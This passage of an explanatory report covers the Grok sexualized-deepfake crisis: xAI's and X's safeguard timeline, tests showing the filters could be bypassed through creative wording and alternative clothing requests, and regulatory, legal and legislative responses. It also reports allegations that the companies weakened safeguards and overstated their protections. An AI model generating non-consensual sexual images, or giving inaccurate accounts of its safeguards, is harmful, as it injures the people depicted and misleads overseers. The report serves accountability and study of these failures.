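- **December 28:** X Corp. started its crisis protocol, and the companies began "sweeps" for images that broke the rules.
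- **January 8–9:** xAI stopped free users from generating images through @Grok. It also says it blocked the account from making sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people.
- **January 14:** xAI says it extended that block to Grok on X and Standalone Grok, for paying users as well. X announced that @Grok would no longer put real people in revealing clothing, and that it would block such images of people in general where they are illegal.
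- **March:** xAI closed Grok Imagine to free users of Standalone Grok and limited what they could generate in its ordinary chat. By June it had also told the commissioner about better detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing.

More than ten days passed between the start of the crisis protocol and the first technical block. By the Times count, @Grok posted most of its 4.4 million images during that time.

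### Did the changes work?

The January measures clearly had an effect on X. AI Forensics found that around half of @Grok's images in its first sample showed people in minimal clothing, but that by January 13–14 the share was below 10%. The January 14 measures could not yet have made much difference, so the drop was due to the earlier ones.

The data help separate the effects of two changes on January 8–9, the removal of free users and the new filter. Paying users had made 22% of the images before then and made virtually all of them afterward. Removing free users would alone have cut the number of images by about three quarters, if paying users had carried on as before. But it would have had little effect on the share of images showing people in minimal clothing, unless paying users wanted very different pictures. That share fell, which suggests the filter was working. A group of 35 state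 attorneys general also accepted that xAI's measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualized images, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice.

In March, X Corp. told the Canadian commissioner that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, an oddly modest claim. The commissioner did not accept this as proof, because X Corp. had not said how many violations there were to begin with. The company may have used a different baseline from AI Forensics, but nobody outside can check without the totals.

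The block was also easy to get around. Conger and colleagues found that by January 22, @Grok was ignoring most requests for bikinis but still producing images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that the app and website still let users make sexual content in private, and AI Forensics had reported on January 20 that Grok could still generate sexualized images of people. These findings are hard to reconcile with xAI's statement that it had extended its protections to Standalone Grok on January 14. Either the extension did not work or it covered much less than the statement suggested.

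Later tests found similar gaps. After X announced its limits, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok dozens of controlled requests and found that the abuse was still possible, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). Judging from Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026), the filters seem to have been built with women in mind. The article also reported that creative wording could still get past them. In April, NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* described dozens of sexualized images of real women that users had posted to X over the previous month.

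In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported deepfakes of celebrities and at least one politician on Grok's website, some of them fully nude. According to AI Directory, the reporters went through hundreds of public Grok Imagine links and found dozens that led to such material. By then xAI had restricted Grok Imagine to paying customers. That had not solved the problem, although some of the images may have been made before the restriction.

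The NBC and WIRED reporters searched for failures, so their finding of dozens of images in a month is not a rate that can be compared with 200,000 a day. AI Forensics' January figures remain the best evidence of how much the number of public images had fallen.

WIRED's review seems to be the latest independent test. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon alleged in lawsuits in November 2026 that abusive images continue to proliferate, particularly on X. The company replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Neither statement is a measurement, and outsiders may struggle to produce one. *Sexualized images on X* (Marsh) reports that X had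 blocked research by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch into sexual deepfakes on the platform. Better figures may come from Canada, where the companies have agreed to give the privacy commissioner an annual outside audit with statistics on how well Grok's safeguards work.

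## What have regulators, governments and courts done?

Canada's privacy commissioner appears to be the only regulator that has finished investigating the deepfakes and published findings against xAI and X Corp. The main British and EU cases are still open, and two US states sued as recently as November 2026. In nearly all of these cases, the companies hold users responsible for the pictures, while regulators and plaintiffs blame the tool and how the companies released it.

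### Canada's findings

Commissioner Philippe Dufresne opened his investigation on January 15, 2026, and reported on June 11. He examined whether the companies had valid consent under Canada's private-sector privacy law to use people's personal information for sexualized deepfakes, and whether a reasonable person would consider that use appropriate.

Canadian organizations generally need express consent if the information is sensitive, if the person would not expect the use, or if the use carries a real risk of significant harm. Dufresne found that all three applied. People who post a vacation photo, for example, do not expect a stranger to use an AI tool to make an image of them undressed.

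X Corp. and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they had no process for getting consent and did not need one, because "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". X Corp. argued that the person who tags @Grok initiates and determines any use of personal information, and xAI said the same of anyone who types a request. Both companies also argued that consent was unnecessary because users made the images for "personal" and "artistic" purposes.

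Dufresne answered that the companies handle the data. Users supply the photo and the request, but both companies' privacy policies describe collecting such material to run their services. The companies then make the deepfake possible with a tool they "developed and deployed", which they host and offer to users as part of a business. He therefore held them accountable for what the tool generates, though users can also be at fault.

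On the second question, Dufresne accepted that the companies had a legitimate business interest in an image editor, but not in one that lets people make sexualized deepfakes without consent. He found that they could have built strong safeguards before launch at comparable cost, and that the harm to the people depicted far outweighed the benefits. He conceded that checking the consent of everyone in a photo might be impractical on a site like X, but did not accept this as an excuse because the companies had created the difficulty themselves. He held that they needed effective safeguards if they could not check consent.

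Some of the most damaging evidence came from the companies' own privacy impact assessments, which set out a product's privacy risks. X Corp. had assessed Aurora, the older image model, and did not update the document for Grok Imagine until March 2026, about eight months after the new model arrived. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. It foresaw that someone might use Grok to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. One protection it cited was a limit on requests from people who weren't logged in, which did little to stop people who tagged @Grok from their own X accounts. xAI did not consider that large numbers of users might make sexualized deepfakes, and it rated occasional ones a "low" risk.

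X Corp. claimed in its updated assessment that the December episode showed how well its incident response worked. Dufresne called the response "insufficient and untimely" because of the ten-day delay before the first technical measures.

Dufresne made five recommendations. The strongest was to suspend Grok Imagine immediately on all the companies' products until they could show that their safeguards were sufficient. The companies disputed his conclusions and said a suspension was not warranted. They accepted the other four recommendations, which include regular monitoring for deepfakes and a formal process for anticipating privacy problems. They also promised quarterly reports with statistics. Dufresne declared the complaint well-founded and unresolved.

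The commissioner cannot issue orders under the current law and has asked for the power to do so and to impose fines, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). He therefore could not force a suspension, and the companies could reject his main recommendation without any immediate penalty.

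### Britain: a large possible fine and a gap in the law

Ofcom can impose much heavier penalties. It contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, protect users from it and remove it quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to make advertisers and payment firms withdraw from a platform, or to make internet providers block it.

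The investigation originally covered X's duties to children as well. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), the regulator had identified that accounts without age verification could, in certain circumstances, still open pornography behind X's age gate. X fixed the problem, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and on October 14 Ofcom set that part of the investigation aside without making findings. It is now focusing on illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material, so the investigation still covers the central allegation about Grok. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional notice of contravention, which must precede a final decision, and said it aimed to publish another update by the end of the year.

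The Act largely does not cover standalone Grok. It applies to services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. It generally does not apply to a picture that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, unless the picture is pornographic, in which case the provider must check users' ages. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it therefore could not investigate standalone Grok for creating illegal images. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks.

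Data-protection law avoids this gap because it covers the use of personal data on any kind of service. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office began investigating X and xAI on February 3 over whether they used personal data lawfully and built in adequate safeguards. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into X that month under the EU's privacy law. Neither regulator appears to have announced a decision.

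### The European Union and France

The European Commission opened its case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the case partly concerns whether X properly assessed and limited the risks of adding Grok's features, including the spread of illegal images and gender-based violence. The Commission is also checking whether X sent it a special risk report before deploying the features.

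Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. In one of them, X described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that X had to assess every version of Grok, either as part of X or as a related system, though X could argue that Grok is a separate service. The Commission had not decided the case by December 3. Vergnolle writes that European regulators are under intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement.

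French ministers reported Grok's output to Paris prosecutors on January 2 as "manifestly illegal". The prosecutors were already investigating X over alleged abuse of its algorithms and fraudulent data extraction, and they widened that criminal investigation to cover sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial. On February 3 investigators searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. Prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to a hearing on April 20. Musk did not appear, and the prosecutors said that absences would not stop the investigation. Vergnolle links to a Le Monde report from March that the prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, but no court has ruled on this.

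### Is it censorship?

On January 9 Keir Starmer, then British prime minister, called the images "disgraceful" and unlawful. He said he had asked for "all options to be on the table", which raised the prospect of a ban on X. Musk replied the next day that the British government was "fascist" and wanted "any excuse for censorship". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US Congress, called for sanctions on Britain if it banned X.

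Musk's objection has some merit as an argument against a ban, which would cut off a great deal of lawful speech because of one feature. Ofcom said that it was unlikely to seek blocking orders routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression, and that the law set a high bar for them. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, ruled out a ban on X.

The objection is much weaker against the investigations, because a regulator can ask whether X did enough to stop crimes without judging anyone's opinions. Sharing intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, was already a crime in Britain, as was possessing such images of children. Mild edits of adults that no criminal law covers are harder cases, because a regulator would have to decide how much humiliation people must tolerate.

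### Blocks and other national responses

Three Southeast Asian governments blocked Grok, though not X as a whole. Indonesia was first, and its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Other countries responded more mildly.

| Country | Action | Date (2026) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok | January 10 | Restored access on February 1 |
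| Malaysia | Blocked Grok | January 11 | Restored access on January 23 |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok | January 16 | Restored access on January 21 |
| Japan | Asked X's Japanese subsidiary for improvements | January 9 | No answer from X a week later; Japan's AI law has no explicit penalties |
| India | A member of parliament asked the IT ministry to review Grok's safeguards | January | No reported outcome |
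| Ireland | Police investigated reports of Grok images | January | 244 investigations by March 3, about half involving child sexual abuse material |

The Philippines ended its block after xAI promised to remove tools that raised child-safety concerns, and Malaysia ended its own after X announced extra safety measures. The blocks got these commitments within days, but there is little sign that the governments waited for proof that the companies had kept them. One day before the Philippines restored access, AI Forensics reported that Grok could still generate sexualized images.

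### Lawsuits and investigations in the United States

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on January 14 into whether xAI had broken state law. On January 23, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general wrote to the company. According to a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, they acknowledged that other AI platforms had similar problems and that "bad actors" were also involved, but argued that Grok "merits special attention".

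The U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI* reports that the attorneys general asked xAI to explain how it would make Grok incapable of producing such images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content. Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* reports that they also wanted safeguards that did more than put the images "behind a paywall".

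Several people who say Grok users targeted them have gone to court:

- Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York on January 15.
- Three Tennessee teenagers sued on March 16 in California, alleging that a Grok user had turned pictures of them into child sexual abuse material. They want damages and an immediate order to stop Grok producing such images. The abusers used yearbook and homecoming photos of one plaintiff, according to the lawsuit as described by Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*.
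- Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, sued in June for misuse of private information.
- In November, more plaintiffs alleged that Grok had made naked images from their childhood photos, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*.

The city of Baltimore sued on March 25 under consumer-protection law. By June, SpaceX had estimated its Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million in a stock-market filing, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

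Virginia and Oregon, which had both signed the January letter, filed separate but coordinated lawsuits on November 23, accusing SpaceX, X and xAI (under its new name) of breaking state consumer-protection laws. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to a "lagging product", and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". As evidence he cites xAI's published instructions for Grok, which told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). He also alleges that restricting the tool to paying users "simply made that generation profitable".

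Jones also alleges that X misled the public in January when it announced limits on edits of real people, because users could still make the images in standalone Grok. This may be easier to prove than a deliberate plan to profit from abuse, which would probably require internal documents or testimony. For the January claim, a court can compare the announcements with what testers got from Grok in the following weeks. Both complaints rely heavily on news reports. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation, and both states also want the return of illegal profits and court orders to stop the practices, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

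The company replied that people had made this material by "deliberately violating our Terms of Service" and working hard to get around its safeguards. It said Grok Imagine's protections are designed to block any request for explicit images of minors or real people, and called for offenders to be prosecuted "to the fullest extent of the law".

xAI has acted on that view in court. In July it sued a man who it said had used Grok to generate sexualized images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported. By late November it had brought at least three federal lawsuits of this kind, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). The attorneys general had asked for action against users, so these suits partly meet their demands. But a user's guilt does not settle whether xAI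 released a dangerous product. The company's record of helping the authorities find offenders is also poor. Harrison Dupré reported that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children found more than 90% of xAI's tips unusable because they lacked key information.

### New laws

Britain passed a law in 2025 against creating intimate images of adults without their consent, but the offense was not yet in force when the outcry began. The government announced on January 12 that it would bring the offense into force, and since February 6 it has been illegal to create such an image or ask for one. The government also announced plans to ban undressing apps.

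In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 gave platforms until May 19, 2026, to set up a process for removing non-consensual intimate images. Platforms must now remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces the rule. The law helps people whose images are already public, but it does not require AI companies to prevent such images from being made, and it may not cover edits that put someone in a bikini.

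In April, Canadian lawmakers amended Bill C-16, a criminal-justice bill, to cover AI-generated images and people who are "nearly nude". They rejected a wider proposal that would have also covered sexualized or humiliating images, such as a person in a transparent swimsuit or covered in blood. In June, the government introduced a separate bill with safety requirements for social media and AI chatbots.

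The EU made the biggest change, adding a ban to the AI Act after the outrage over Grok (Brussels Signal, *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules*, 2026). The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or sexual activity without explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. For a company of SpaceX's size, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

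The ban covers apps built for undressing people and, according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), general-purpose systems if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A provider therefore has to plan for foreseeable misuse and cannot escape responsibility just by blaming its users. Because the rule applies to AI systems themselves, it can cover standalone Grok. However, it may not cover much of what @Grok posted in January, since a picture of an adult in an AI-generated bikini does not necessarily show intimate parts.

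Enforcement has barely begun. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of undressing tools, but nine of the ten leading undressing sites were still online in the EU on the day the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).
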